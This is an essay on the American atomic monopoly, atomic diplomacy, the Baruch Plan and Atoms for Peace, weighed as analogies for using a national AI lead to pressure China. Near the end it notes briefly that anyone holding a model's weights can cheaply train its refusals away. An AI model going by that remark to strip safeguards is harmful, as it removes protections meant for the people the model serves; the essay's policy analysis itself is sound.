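The first rival never falls more than four months behind, but its gap grows from 5 points to 40. At the original pace of 15 points a year, gaining 40 points would take two years and eight months. By month 16 the second rival is 60 points behind, and at the same pace it would need four years to reach the leader's current score, about as long as the atomic monopoly lasted.

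A company with the best AI can use it to build the next model, which is why Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could be decisive and Amodei thinks a temporary lead might become permanent. In the 1940s the United States couldn't use its bombs to design better ones, so having them first didn't make its research faster.

The example assumes that the acceleration continues for a year. It might not, because AI researchers also need chips to run their experiments, which take time however clever the researchers are. The second rival would probably speed up somewhat too, since it could copy published methods and learn from the leader's models once they were on sale. No one could predict how a war would go from 60 points on an index.

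The leader would also need to know how far ahead it was. In July 1948, the CIA's best guess of how much longer the monopoly would last was about four times the actual time. Aschenbrenner wants a two-year lead and would like to be able to spend six months of it on safety. A government that believed it had two years, but had overestimated its lead by the same proportion as the CIA, would have less than six months in total.

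## What the monopoly won for the United States in negotiation

James Byrnes, who became secretary of state in July 1945, expected the bomb to make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. Historians use the term "atomic diplomacy" for attempts to win concessions by possessing the bomb, without dropping it. Byrnes tried this within weeks of Hiroshima, without success. Over the next four years the Soviet Union made very few concessions that anyone can trace to the American monopoly.

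### London, September 1945

The foreign ministers of the wartime Allies met in London on 11 September to draft peace treaties with Germany's former partners. Byrnes refused to discuss treaties with Romania and Bulgaria until their pro-Soviet governments became more democratic. Stimson wrote in his diary that Byrnes was going to London with "the implied threat of the bomb in his pocket", according to a history published by OSTI, the Department of Energy's information office. Stimson warned Truman that negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would make the Soviets more suspicious.

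Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, brought up the bomb himself, asking Byrnes at a tense moment whether he had an "atomic bomb in his side pocket".

Stalin was on holiday by the Black Sea and directed Molotov by cable, in an exchange that Pechatnov (1999) quotes at length in *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…*. Stalin told Molotov to make no concessions on Romania, and on 27 September he ordered "complete adamancy" and said there was no need to grieve if the conference failed. Molotov was more flexible and would have made a deal if the Americans had given way on either the Balkans or Japan, where the Soviet Union wanted a share in running the occupation. The Americans gave way on neither, and the conference ended in early October without even a joint statement.

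Pechatnov thinks Stalin was especially tough because he wanted to devalue the Americans' "atomic ace". This is an interpretation, since the instructions Pechatnov quotes are mostly about Romania, Japan and procedure, and Stalin would have wanted to keep Romania even if nobody had invented the bomb. But *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a book chapter on the monopoly years, also describes Molotov's hard line in London as a deliberate show that nuclear weapons wouldn't intimidate his country.

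The Soviets gained nothing either. Byrnes had refused them a share of power in Japan and a trusteeship over Tripolitania, part of Libya. He was now disillusioned with the bomb as a diplomatic weapon.

### Eastern Europe

At Yalta in February 1945, Stalin promised free elections in the countries his army was liberating, and Washington wanted him to keep the promise. In December Byrnes settled for much less, agreeing to recognise the Romanian government if it took in two opposition politicians and promised elections, which the communists then rigged. By the spring of 1948 communists also ruled Bulgaria, Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia.

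American officials protested but didn't threaten to use the bomb. Such a threat would have been hard to believe, because few people could imagine Truman destroying Soviet cities over cabinet posts in Bucharest. Stalin also had the easier task, since his troops were already there and he only had to leave them in place, while the United States had to make him change course.

### Truman's ultimatum over Iran

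Iran looks at first like the monopoly's one clear success. Soviet and British troops had occupied the country during the war and were supposed to leave by 2 March 1946. The Soviets stayed in the north, where they had helped set up a separatist government in Iranian Azerbaijan. The United States wanted them out, and by May they had gone.

In April 1952 Truman said he had forced the Soviet troops out with an ultimatum to Stalin. Senator Henry Jackson later told a more dramatic version that he said he had heard from Truman. In TIME's *Good Old Days*, Jackson describes the president summoning the Soviet ambassador and threatening to use the bomb unless the troops left within 48 hours. Jackson said they "moved in 24 hours."

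Thorpe (1978), in *Truman's Ultimatum to Stalin on the 1946 Azerbaijan Crisis*, calls the ultimatum a myth that Truman created and scholars kept alive. Gasanly recounts that Truman, when asked to publish the document, admitted that it didn't exist. Historians have found no record of direct American military pressure.

Soviet records also contradict Jackson's timetable. Ashurov (1946), in *Memo from a Telegraph Report of Ashurov from Tehran*, reported that the Soviet ambassador and the Iranian prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, had exchanged letters on 5 April agreeing that Soviet troops would leave within a month and a half of 24 March and that the two countries would create an oil company. In May Stalin (1946) told the Azerbaijani leader that Iran was not in a deep revolutionary crisis and the best course was to get concessions from Qavam.

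The United States got what it wanted, but Stalin thought he was getting oil in exchange. Iran later went back on the oil agreement, and Stalin neither retaliated nor sent his troops back. If the bomb influenced him in Iran at all, it may have been at that point.

### The bombers sent during the Berlin blockade

The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, rather than wait for its own bomb, because the Western powers had just agreed to create a West German state. Molotov thought that losing Germany would amount to having lost the last war. Washington wanted to stay in Berlin and go ahead with the new state.

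On 15 July the United States announced that it was sending sixty B-29s to Britain. They landed at three air bases there on 17 and 18 July, according to EUCOM's *History of Bombers in Europe*. B-29s had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so sending them clearly hinted at atomic attack. But these planes could not carry atomic bombs, and the Americans sent none with them. The Soviets probably knew this, and their behaviour didn't change.

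The blockade lasted another ten months. Stalin lifted it in May 1949, once the airlift had proved able to supply the city. The Americans kept their access to Berlin and got their West German state, while Stalin got a meeting of foreign ministers. The airlift contributed far more to this American victory than the bombers did.

Fear of the bomb may have restrained the Soviets during the Berlin airlift. They did not jam the airlift's radar, and their officers kept helping to manage the air routes at a joint safety centre. They also let a good deal of food and coal into West Berlin from their own zone. Cox, writing in a Royal Air Force journal, thinks they could not have stopped the airlift without an act of war, although jamming alone might have come close. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes their caution partly to a fear that any war would turn nuclear, but notes that there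 is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders weighed the bomb in their decisions about Berlin.

### Why the threat was weak

The United States had few bombs for most of the monopoly, and getting them to a target was difficult. From 1946 to mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, and Battle counts 22 in 1947. The bombers needed foreign bases to reach the Soviet Union. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept the bombs, and in 1948 a team of 39 people took nearly two days to assemble one.

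In late 1948, General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, the bomber force that would have carried out an atomic attack. He ordered a simulated raid, and no crew hit the target. In half of the 303 bombing runs, the bomb would have missed by more than 10,100 feet, or nearly two miles.

The Soviet army was a bigger problem. In March 1949 the Western powers could muster about ten divisions in Europe. The Soviet Union had 30 to 35 in Eastern Europe and around 140 more at home. American intelligence analysts thought the Soviet army could overrun the whole continent in about six months, and some thought two. If the United States bombed Moscow, it could expect the Soviet army to take Paris.

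Truman was also reluctant to use the bomb again. In September 1948 he approved a policy that the country must be ready to use atomic weapons in a war, but he told his defense secretary that he prayed he would never have to make the decision. The Soviet government tried to make it harder for him to use the bomb by running a propaganda campaign to turn world opinion against it.

Stalin publicly dismissed the bomb, telling an interviewer in September 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten "those with weak nerves" and could not decide a war. But he took them very seriously in private and spent heavily on building his own. Andrei Gromyko, the diplomat in Jackson's story, recalled that the General Staff worried about what even 10 or 15 American bombs could do to Soviet cities. Stalin's fear gave him a reason to refuse American demands, because he thought that giving in to one threat would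 invite others.

### The Harmon Report

In October 1948 the secretary of defense asked for an estimate of what an atomic offensive would achieve. Six officers, two from each service, answered in a secret report dated 12 May 1949, the day the Berlin blockade ended. Harmon, Rice and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, studied the opening phase of the current war plan, in which bombers would attack 70 urban areas in about 30 days. They expected these results:

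- Soviet industry would lose 30 to 40% of its capacity, though not permanently.
- As many as 2.7 million people would die and another 4 million would be injured or otherwise harmed, out of 28 million in the target cities.
- The Soviet government would not surrender, and most of its people would become more willing to fight.
- The Soviet army could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. Shortages, above all of fuel, would weaken it later.

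The estimate assumed that every bomb reached its target area, because the officers had orders to leave the chances of delivery to another study. They also assumed that half the bombs would land within 3,000 feet of the aiming point. In LeMay's exercise, that distance was 10,100 feet. At that accuracy, if misses follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, only about 6% of bombs would land within 3,000 feet (1 − 0.5^((3,000/10,100)²)). Crews had probably improved by May, but the real results could easily have been much worse than the estimate.

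Harmon and colleagues still saw the bomb as the only way to do serious damage quickly, and wanted the country to be ready to deliver as many bombs as possible early in a war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff broadly agreed. They added that the oil industry would suffer more than average, and they treated the psychological findings as informed opinion.

Historians usually estimate that about 27 million Soviet people died in the Second World War, and Stalin's government survived it. The worst attack in the report would have killed about a tenth as many. Stalin had good reason to avoid another war on anything like the scale of the last one, but he could threaten to endure it.

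### The historians' dispute

Gar Alperovitz argued in Atomic Diplomacy (1965) that Truman put off a confrontation over Eastern Europe until the bomb was ready, and that American leaders used it on Japan largely to make the Soviet Union more manageable. Byrnes's hopes for the London conference fit this account. The claim about Hiroshima is much more disputed, because the same leaders also wanted to end the war quickly. Even if Alperovitz was right about their intentions, the policy failed.

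John Lewis Gaddis, in We Now Know (1997), emphasises how little political advantage the United States got from the monopoly. Holloway thinks it "probably made the Soviet Union more restrained in its use of force", but also made the Soviets less willing to compromise, because they were afraid of seeming weak.

Others credit the monopoly with preventing a war. Churchill said in March 1949 that without the American bomb, Europe would already have become communist and London would have been bombarded. Stalin was cautious. In August 1945 he asked for an occupation zone on the northern Japanese island of Hokkaido, Truman refused, and within two weeks the Soviet military had forbidden any ship or plane to approach the island. A year later Stalin dropped a demand for control over the Turkish Straits. But his country was also exhausted, and few senior American officials expected it to start a war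 deliberately. Nobody has shown that Stalin planned an invasion, so the bomb may not have prevented one.

Strategists distinguish deterrence, which stops a rival from doing something, from compellence, which makes it do something it doesn't want to do. The monopoly probably helped with deterrence, but clear cases of compellence are hard to find in the four years it lasted. Aschenbrenner and Amodei need compellence, because they want China to give up the competition and accept rules it didn't choose.

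### Whether superintelligence would do better

Aschenbrenner's best answer is that the early bomb was useful for little except threatening to kill huge numbers of people. A superintelligence could also do smaller things, such as shutting down an army's computers, and in Situational Awareness he expects it to be able to disarm even a nuclear rival "without taking significant casualties".

If so, shortages would matter much less than they did in the 1940s. Anyone with enough chips can run more copies of a model, and a cyberattack doesn't need a bomber base. Drones and missile interceptors would still take time to build.

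A president might also feel freer to use an AI lead than Truman did to use the bomb. Truman would not have destroyed a city over Romania, but a modern president might well turn off a radar network over a comparable dispute. A president would not feel as free to use every weapon Aschenbrenner has in mind, since they include drone swarms that threaten opposing leaders, officials and their families with instant death.

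China's nuclear missiles could protect it as Soviet divisions protected Stalin, and an attempt to disarm it would have to be almost perfect. If a country had 600 warheads, an attack that destroyed 99% of them would leave six, and most modern warheads are far more powerful than the bombs that worried the Soviet General Staff. A president would have to be sure of success without ever having tried such an attack. China could also respond to American pressure by using its forces facing Taiwan to attack the island, which makes most of the world's best chips.

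The United States might also find it harder to prove that an AI threat was real. After Hiroshima everyone knew what the bomb could do, and knowing didn't help them to stop it. If the United States showed China which Chinese systems an AI could shut down, China could repair them, but if it kept the methods secret, Beijing might not believe the threat. A demonstration on a few systems would partly solve this problem, though China would still have to guess how many others were vulnerable.

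Chinese leaders would also have Stalin's reason for looking unafraid, and they would give up more by conceding. The Americans wanted Stalin to loosen his hold on his neighbours, whereas the AI strategies call for China to stop developing a technology they treat as the basis of its future power. Aschenbrenner could reply that Stalin was able to hold out because he expected to have his own bomb within a few years, and that China would have nothing to wait for once the leader was pulling away. This is a real difference from the 1940s, but it produces a concession only if Beijing is convinced that it can't catch up, and Aschenbrenner warns that this is also when it would be tempted to strike first.

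## The Baruch Plan and why the Soviet Union refused it

The Baruch Plan of June 1946 is the American offer from the monopoly years that most resembles the bargains Aschenbrenner and Amodei want to make with China.

Byrnes turned to international control after his failure in London. At a conference in Moscow in December 1945, Stalin agreed to a UN commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly created the twelve-member commission a month later. Byrnes then needed a proposal for it.

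### The Acheson–Lilienthal Report

Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, led the work on an American proposal. Their report came out in March 1946. Oppenheimer wrote most of it, after teaching his colleagues how a bomb worked.

Oppenheimer and his colleagues started from the view that inspectors alone couldn't stop a country from making bombs. A reactor that generates power can also make plutonium, so an inspector at a national plant would have to guess what its owner intended. They proposed that a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own and run every dangerous activity, from mining and refining uranium to operating the plants that made bomb fuel. Countries could still have laboratories and power stations, under licence and with fuel from the authority.

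This would make cheating much easier to spot. If only the authority could legally run a uranium plant, inspectors who found anyone else running one would know it was a violation.

The authority would also do its own research on atomic explosives, so that its staff could recognise a secret bomb programme. It would spread its plants across many countries so that, if the arrangement collapsed, each country could seize the plants on its own soil but none could seize them all.

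Part of the scheme depended on Oppenheimer's hope that reactor fuel could be "denatured" by mixing in another form of the same element to make it unusable in bombs. The report acknowledged that a country with advanced plants could remove the additive. Other scientists, and Groves, attacked the idea within weeks, and nobody has made it practical.

The report also left open when the Americans would stop making bombs, and whether they would destroy the existing ones or give them to the UN. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, whose study *International Control of Powerful Technology* is the fullest attempt to draw lessons from the episode, think the report was probably vague about the existing bombs on purpose. Some Americans wanted to destroy them and others wanted a UN police force to have them.

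### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to represent the United States on the UN commission, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. His plan left more of the mining and refining to private companies than the report had, and it added punishment for violations.

Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) has the full text of his speech of 14 June. He wanted the treaty to fix penalties for five offences:

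- having or using an atomic bomb illegally
- having or separating material for one
- seizing the authority's property
- interfering with its work
- running a dangerous project without its licence

Punishment would be "immediate, swift, and sure". Under the UN Charter, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could each veto a Security Council decision to punish anyone. Baruch wanted to suspend the veto for atomic offences because he thought a country that seized one of the authority's plants could have a bomb within 12 months.

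The delegates applauded, but in private many called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. Acheson thought the clause was irrelevant, and so did the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce. If the Soviet Union broke the treaty, the other countries could only stop it by going to war or threatening to, and they didn't need a Security Council vote for that. Baruch had told the public so often that the clause was essential that he later had little room to compromise.

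### Who gave up what, and when

Baruch left the exact timetable to the authority's future charter, but his speech fixes the order:

1. During the negotiations, the United States would tell other countries enough about atomic energy for them to understand its proposals.
2. Once the treaty was ratified and the authority existed, all members would give it the further information it needed to do its job.
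3. As one of its first tasks, the authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control. The Soviet Union would have to let the surveyors in and reveal its ore.
4. In later stages, countries would hand over their dangerous plants. For the United States this meant Hanford and Oak Ridge.
5. When the whole system was working, with punishments in place, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and give the authority everything it knew about production.

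The survey formally applied to every country equally, but the Soviet Union had more to lose from it. Wallace wrote that the Soviets had only two cards to play: American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their ore. The United States was asking for this information before it decided whether to continue with the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have walked out halfway through, having learned a great deal and given up little.

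The United States could meanwhile have continued to make bombs. If the early stages had taken two years and production had gone as it actually did, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to foreign surveyors while the American arsenal grew from about nine bombs to fifty.

Baruch justified this order by saying that a country needs "more than words to reassure it" before it gives up a winning weapon. The Americans also relied on the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army, and they could find a secret Soviet bomb programme only by inspecting sites in person. In December 1945 the State Department had drafted a looser plan, in which countries could start one stage before finishing the previous one. Truman was upset when Byrnes left the passages on stages out of the version he presented in Moscow, and Byrnes had to put them back.

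### Gromyko's reply

Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order. All countries would sign a ban on making or using atomic weapons, and would destroy any they had within three months of the treaty taking effect. Two committees under the Security Council would then organise the exchange of scientific information and see that countries kept the agreement.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch | Gromyko |
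|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The authority owns them | Companies or states can run many of them, under the authority's supervision | Each country keeps its own |
| Plants that make bomb fuel | The authority owns them | The authority manages them and owns what they make | Each country keeps its own |
| American bombs | Given up at some later stage | Given up once control is working | Destroyed within three months |
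| Punishment | No fixed penalties | Fixed penalties for five offences | Each country punishes offenders under its own laws |
| Veto | Not discussed | None over punishment | Applies to all atomic matters |

The United States couldn't accept this. It would have had to destroy its bombs with no way of checking whether the Soviets were building their own, which they were. If inspectors had caught them later, Soviet courts would have judged the case and the Soviet delegate could have vetoed any action by the Security Council.

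Gromyko's plan was less one-sided than it looks, because the Americans would have kept their plants, trained staff and designs, and so could have rebuilt their small arsenal well before the Soviets built their first bomb. The historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, don't think the Soviet government expected anyone to accept the plan. They think it wanted propaganda, and perhaps hints about how the American programme worked.

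### The vote and the slow end of the talks

Baruch's team didn't want to reject the Soviet plan openly so early, and instead leaked its objections to the press. But Gromyko openly refused the American plan on 24 July, according to Nuremberg.Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021).

In October Dmitry Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, complained to Moscow that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense". He thought this looked weak because the delegation seemed to oppose any kind of inspection. David Holloway uses Stalin's files to describe what happened next, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. On 29 October Molotov told the General Assembly that the American plan was a way to keep the monopoly, and warned that the other side might one day have atomic bombs too, "and perhaps something else". He proposed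 general disarmament, starting with a ban on atomic weapons.

Molotov (1946), in *Cable No. 198, Molotov to Druzhkov [Stalin]*, reported on 7 November that the Americans were attacking his proposal because it didn't mention international control. (Druzhkov was a cover name for Stalin.) Molotov suggested adding permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council. Stalin agreed in a cable two days later and said that instructions on using the veto were for internal use, and that Soviet speakers should stress that their country had never misused it. Later that month Stalin approved two control commissions, a permanent one for atomic energy and a temporary one for other arms, and told Molotov not to draw attention to the second being temporary.

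By the end of 1946, Stalin was willing to talk about inspection. On 14 December a committee of the whole General Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution on disarmament that used much of Molotov's wording. But the resolution was not binding, and the Soviets still wanted the inspectors to work under a body where they had a veto and the ban to come first.

At the end of December, the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted 10–0 for a report containing Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to OSTI's *International Control*, the Soviets' stated reason was that the plan didn't prohibit the bomb.

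The plan failed because everyone knew the Soviets could block it at the next step, in the Security Council, and because it was useless without them anyway. People often say that the Soviets vetoed it there, but the December vote took place in the commission, where nobody had a veto, and the Soviets didn't vote against the report. Even Zaidi and Dafoe's summary places that vote in the Security Council. The ten votes and two abstentions add up to twelve, which was the size of the commission, whereas the Security Council then had eleven members.

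The talks went on for years after that. In March 1947 the Security Council asked the commission for a second report. Around the middle of the year Oppenheimer visited Baruch's successor, Frederick Osborn, to ask him to withdraw the United States from the negotiations. In November Molotov declared in Moscow that the secret of the atomic bomb no longer existed, as Papers Past's *Molotov Speaks Of Atomic Bomb* records. His government had the bomb's design by then but was still almost 22 months from a test.

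The Soviet Union vetoed Security Council approval of the commission's reports in June 1948, more than a year after the plan had failed. According to Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Soviet diplomats were instructed that November to respond to a proposal for national quotas on atomic production by saying that quotas were useless without a ban on atomic weapons. The commission stopped work in 1949, and the United Nations formally dissolved it in 1952.

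According to a 1949 parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand, the Soviets complained that the Baruch Plan "postponed everything essential" and accused the Americans of losing interest in inspection as soon as the Soviet Union proposed it. The first complaint was fair, but the second wasn't, because the Acheson–Lilienthal Report had started from the belief that inspection wasn't enough.

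### Why Stalin said no

In August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech, Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he never slowed it down for the talks. Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin wouldn't have given up his own bomb. This is the best-supported explanation for the Soviet refusal, though Gromyko was recalling events from forty years earlier. He also said that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons", so his account doesn't show what Stalin would have done if he had believed the Americans would disarm.

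The order of the stages gave Stalin a second reason to refuse. The Soviet Union would have had to stop its bomb programme while the Americans kept theirs, and if the agreement failed, American scientists would still have known how to make a bomb. When Pravda, the Communist Party newspaper, first attacked the plan in detail, it asked why the United States could go on making bombs for most of the process.

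But the plan would eventually have benefited the Soviet Union too, which had no working reactor when Baruch gave his speech in June 1946. The authority would have spread its plants around the world, presumably including Soviet territory, and Baruch estimated that a country that seized such a plant might have a bomb in 12 months. On its own, the Soviet Union took 38 months from the speech to test one. A Soviet planner who expected the treaty to break down might therefore have liked the plan's last stages, but the Soviet Union would first have had to go through the early ones, with the Americans free to leave at any time.

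Inspection itself was dangerous for a state as closed as Stalin's. Foreigners surveying the country for uranium would also have seen factories, railways and perhaps labour camps. American war planners in the late 1940s knew so little about the country that they had great trouble choosing targets, so a survey would have been useful to them. Zaidi and Dafoe borrow a general point here from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Inspectors have to see enough to catch a cheat, but a country will only let them see so much before it fears it has become easier to attack. If inspectors need to see more than the country will allow, no inspection scheme can satisfy both sides. In 1946 inspectors needed to see a lot because there were no satellites. The Soviet Union had reason to show them little, since only the United States had atomic bombers.

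Stalin's approval of inspection bodies in November doesn't refute this. Holloway notes that it made sense for Stalin to criticise the American plan while offering a coherent alternative, whether or not he wanted an agreement. The Soviets never had to show how much access they would allow inspectors in practice.

The Soviets also expected the Americans to run the authority. Skobeltsyn thought any such organisation would probably be American in practice. The December vote supported his view, since only Poland sided with the Soviet Union. Acheson and Lippmann were right that the veto would not affect whether a violation led to war. But the authority would also have made many smaller decisions, such as where to build plants and who got fuel for power stations, and on those a friendly majority would have been very useful to the Americans.

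American officials didn't much expect the Soviets to accept. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) quotes Nic Lewis, a historian at Los Alamos, who calls the plan a "long shot" because everyone knew the Soviets opposed Western inspectors and sanctions they couldn't veto. By mid-1946 the Truman administration had largely given up on an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. The historian Shane Maddock cites the view that Baruch designed the plan as a propaganda ploy from the start.

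That helps explain why nobody offered Stalin a better deal, though it can't explain why he refused. Baruch and his advisers preferred no deal to a weaker one, because they thought that without a deal the United States would dominate atomic weapons for decades. If they had known the monopoly would last only about three more years, they would have had more reason to compromise. This is a problem for any strategy of bargaining from a lead, because a government that thinks it is far ahead has little reason to make its offer attractive.

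Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that a better offer would have worked, because any of several causes would have been enough to make the plan fail. They can imagine success only in a very different world, for example if the United States and the Soviet Union had been equal in both atomic and conventional forces, or if the Soviet Union had accepted a junior place in world affairs. They also mention the historian Vladislav Zubok's suggestion that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

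In 1948, Oppenheimer thought Soviet refusal to cooperate was an essential part of why the plan had failed. But he also blamed his own government for relying on debates at the UN instead of going directly to the Soviet leaders, and for preaching openness while guarding its secrets.

### How support for international control rose and fell

Zaidi and Dafoe are more interested in how the plan got so far than in why it failed. The American government had just spent almost $2 billion creating an atomic industry. In 1946 it officially proposed to hand that industry to an international body with powers over every country, though no government was proposing anything similar for tanks or battleships.

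They give four reasons. First, most people expected the next big war to be atomic and to destroy whole cities. Second, a terrible war had just ended, so ordinary diplomacy seemed to have failed. Third, governments were already creating new institutions such as the UN. Fourth, the atomic scientists, who had suddenly become famous, organised to campaign for control, and about thirty of them went to Washington in the last three months of 1945.

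But much of the support was shallow, coming from people who could help get a plan adopted but wouldn't make sacrifices to save it. Groves told Congress in January 1946 that the choice was between an enforceable agreement to outlaw atomic weapons and American supremacy, and that if there were to be such weapons "we must have the best, the biggest and the most". Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic policy in the State Department and away from Congress. Other officials thought that negotiating would please the public, and that they could blame the Soviets if the talks failed.

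Public opinion was just as unsteady. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans didn't want to share the secret of the bomb, while 90% thought other countries would soon have it anyway. A month later only 17% supported control through the Security Council, but 67% wanted the great powers to agree never to use atomic bombs in war. Truman gave in to the general mood and committed the country to international control before Byrnes tried to get anything in return. The historian John Lewis Gaddis thinks this reduced Truman's bargaining power.

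Support fell quickly in early 1946. In February newspapers reported that Soviet spies had tried to obtain atomic secrets in Canada and the United States, and Zaidi and Dafoe think Groves may have leaked the story. That month George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, sent a long telegram arguing that Soviet expansion made cooperation hopeless. The crises over Iran and Turkey seemed to prove him right. Truman decided not to reward aggressive Soviet behaviour with concessions. So the United States made its most generous offer to the Soviet Union just as American leaders were losing interest in having it accepted.

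In December 1944 Stimson wanted political concessions from the Soviets in return for atomic information, but by September 1945, days before he retired, he wanted a direct agreement with them. Zaidi and Dafoe suspect that leaving office made this easier, because he could shape his legacy with little risk to himself. They advise people who want bold agreements to look for officials who are about to leave office.

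Secrecy made the debate worse because Groves controlled the information and could dismiss anyone who doubted his twenty-year forecast as ignorant of the facts. An American war plan from January 1946 assumed 196 bombs, when the real number was about seven. Yet Groves approved the publication of an official account of how the Americans had made the bomb. He thought it would be of little use to the Soviets, but their secret police printed 30,000 copies in Russian.

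The scientists were essential but easy to push aside. Nobody else on the Acheson committee could have designed the authority. But Kennan thought the scientists he met were as innocent about politics as small children, and Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby" after one bad meeting. In 1946 the scientists put far more effort into keeping the army from running atomic energy at home than into studying the American plan for international control. When Truman appointed Baruch, they were unhappy but had no response prepared. Zaidi and Dafoe think today's technical experts should learn how politics works and find allies early, and that this may do more good than a little extra research.

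### How far the case carries over to AI

Some campaigners see the plan as a missed chance. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* (2024) presents it as the alternative to decades of mutual assured destruction, and concludes that agreements on AI should make it less painful for governments to give up sovereignty. But it describes the plan as the complete nuclear disarmament of the United States without mentioning that the disarmament would have come last, which was a large part of the Soviet objection.

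Zaidi and Dafoe are more careful, and most of the differences they list would make AI harder to control than the bomb was. AI is already a major industry in many countries, and its accidents are harder to imagine and to prevent. In 1946 the public had seen pictures of Hiroshima, while people who worry about superintelligence mostly have to argue from theory. The Hugging Face attack of 2026 was alarming, but far less destructive than the bombing of Hiroshima.

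They also note that more atomic bombs add little once a country has enough to strike back after being attacked. It can then agree to a limit without becoming much weaker. They see no such threshold for AI, so a country that accepted a limit might keep falling further behind one that cheated.

Some differences from the 1940s give more reason for hope. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe thought that today's great powers knew more about each other than the Americans and Soviets had, and that their interests clashed less directly.

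The plan's technical weakness would be worse with AI. Control is easiest when inspectors can separate dangerous uses from useful ones, which denaturing was supposed to make possible. AI companies try something similar when they train a model to refuse dangerous requests. In 1946 a country would at least have needed a large and complicated plant to undo the denaturing, but someone with a model's weights can often train the refusals away cheaply.

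## Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as models for sharing AI

The United States made its next big offer on atomic energy seven years after proposing the Baruch Plan, and by then the Soviet Union had the bomb too. Aschenbrenner models his offer to China on the policy that followed, which traded civilian nuclear help for nonproliferation. In *Situational Awareness*, he calls that policy "the only path that's been shown to work" and adds that it was "ultimately underwritten by American military power". Amodei makes a more modest claim, calling the entente's offer "a bit analogous to 'Atoms for Peace'" (quoted in Corr, 2025, *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*).

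The policy worked fairly well on countries that didn't have the bomb. But it didn't get the Soviet Union to stop building bombs, and both men want China, the main rival, to stop competing.

### Eisenhower's offer

President Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, more than four years after the first Soviet atomic test. He said that any American monopoly had "ceased to exist several years ago", and he expected other countries, possibly all of them, to learn how to make the bomb eventually (Eisenhower Library, *Atoms for Peace*, 1953).

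Eisenhower proposed that the countries with nuclear material, necessarily including the Soviet Union, each donate some of it to a new International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency would guard the material and distribute it for use in power stations, medicine and farming. Regular donations would gradually leave less material for weapons. He thought countries could start with small amounts and avoid the suspicion that came with any plan for complete worldwide inspection.

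He was therefore asking both rivals to give something up, but this part of the plan failed. The bank was never created, according to *The Nuclear Power Bargain* in *Issues in Science and Technology*. At the height of the Cold War the two countries had 60,000 to 80,000 warheads between them, according to a history by the Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev on the International Panel on Fissile Materials website.

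Technology sharing went ahead without the bank. The United Nations approved the IAEA in October 1956 and it began work the following year, according to Milestone Documents' *Dwight D. Eisenhower*. The Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019) describes how both superpowers gave up secrecy in the 1950s and began sharing nuclear technology with allies such as France and China. Nuclear Engineering International puts American exports of highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a research reactor or a bomb, at over 25 tons, and Soviet exports at over 11 tons. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the fissile part of that uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb, so the American exports alone could have made several hundred.

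### The bargain of 1968

France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in October 1964, and American and Soviet officials worried about which country would be next. The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired an eighteen-nation disarmament committee in Geneva. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) recounts that they negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty in private and presented identical drafts to the committee on 24 August 1967.

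It helped that neither superpower had to change its policy much. Selezneva (2025), in *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*, points out that both had refused to hand over nuclear weapons to other countries since the start of the nuclear age. By about 1960, however, they had begun to waver. The Soviet Union had promised to help China get the bomb, and the United States was considering a joint NATO nuclear force that would give West Germany a role in nuclear decisions. The Soviets strongly objected to the NATO force, and talks on the treaty made little progress until Washington dropped the plan for the force in 1965.

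Governments began signing the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons on 1 July 1968, nearly nineteen years after the American monopoly ended. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* has the text. Its main terms are:

- **Articles I and II:** countries with nuclear weapons won't give them to anyone or help others make them. The other members won't make or accept them.
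- **Article III:** members without nuclear weapons let the IAEA check that they aren't diverting nuclear material to make bombs.
- **Article IV:** every member has a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and all will share equipment and knowledge as fully as possible.
- **Article VI:** all members will negotiate "in good faith" towards ending the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament.
- **Article X:** a member can leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

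Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty defined a nuclear-weapon state as any country that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. This let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their bombs, and the treaty did not stop them from making more.
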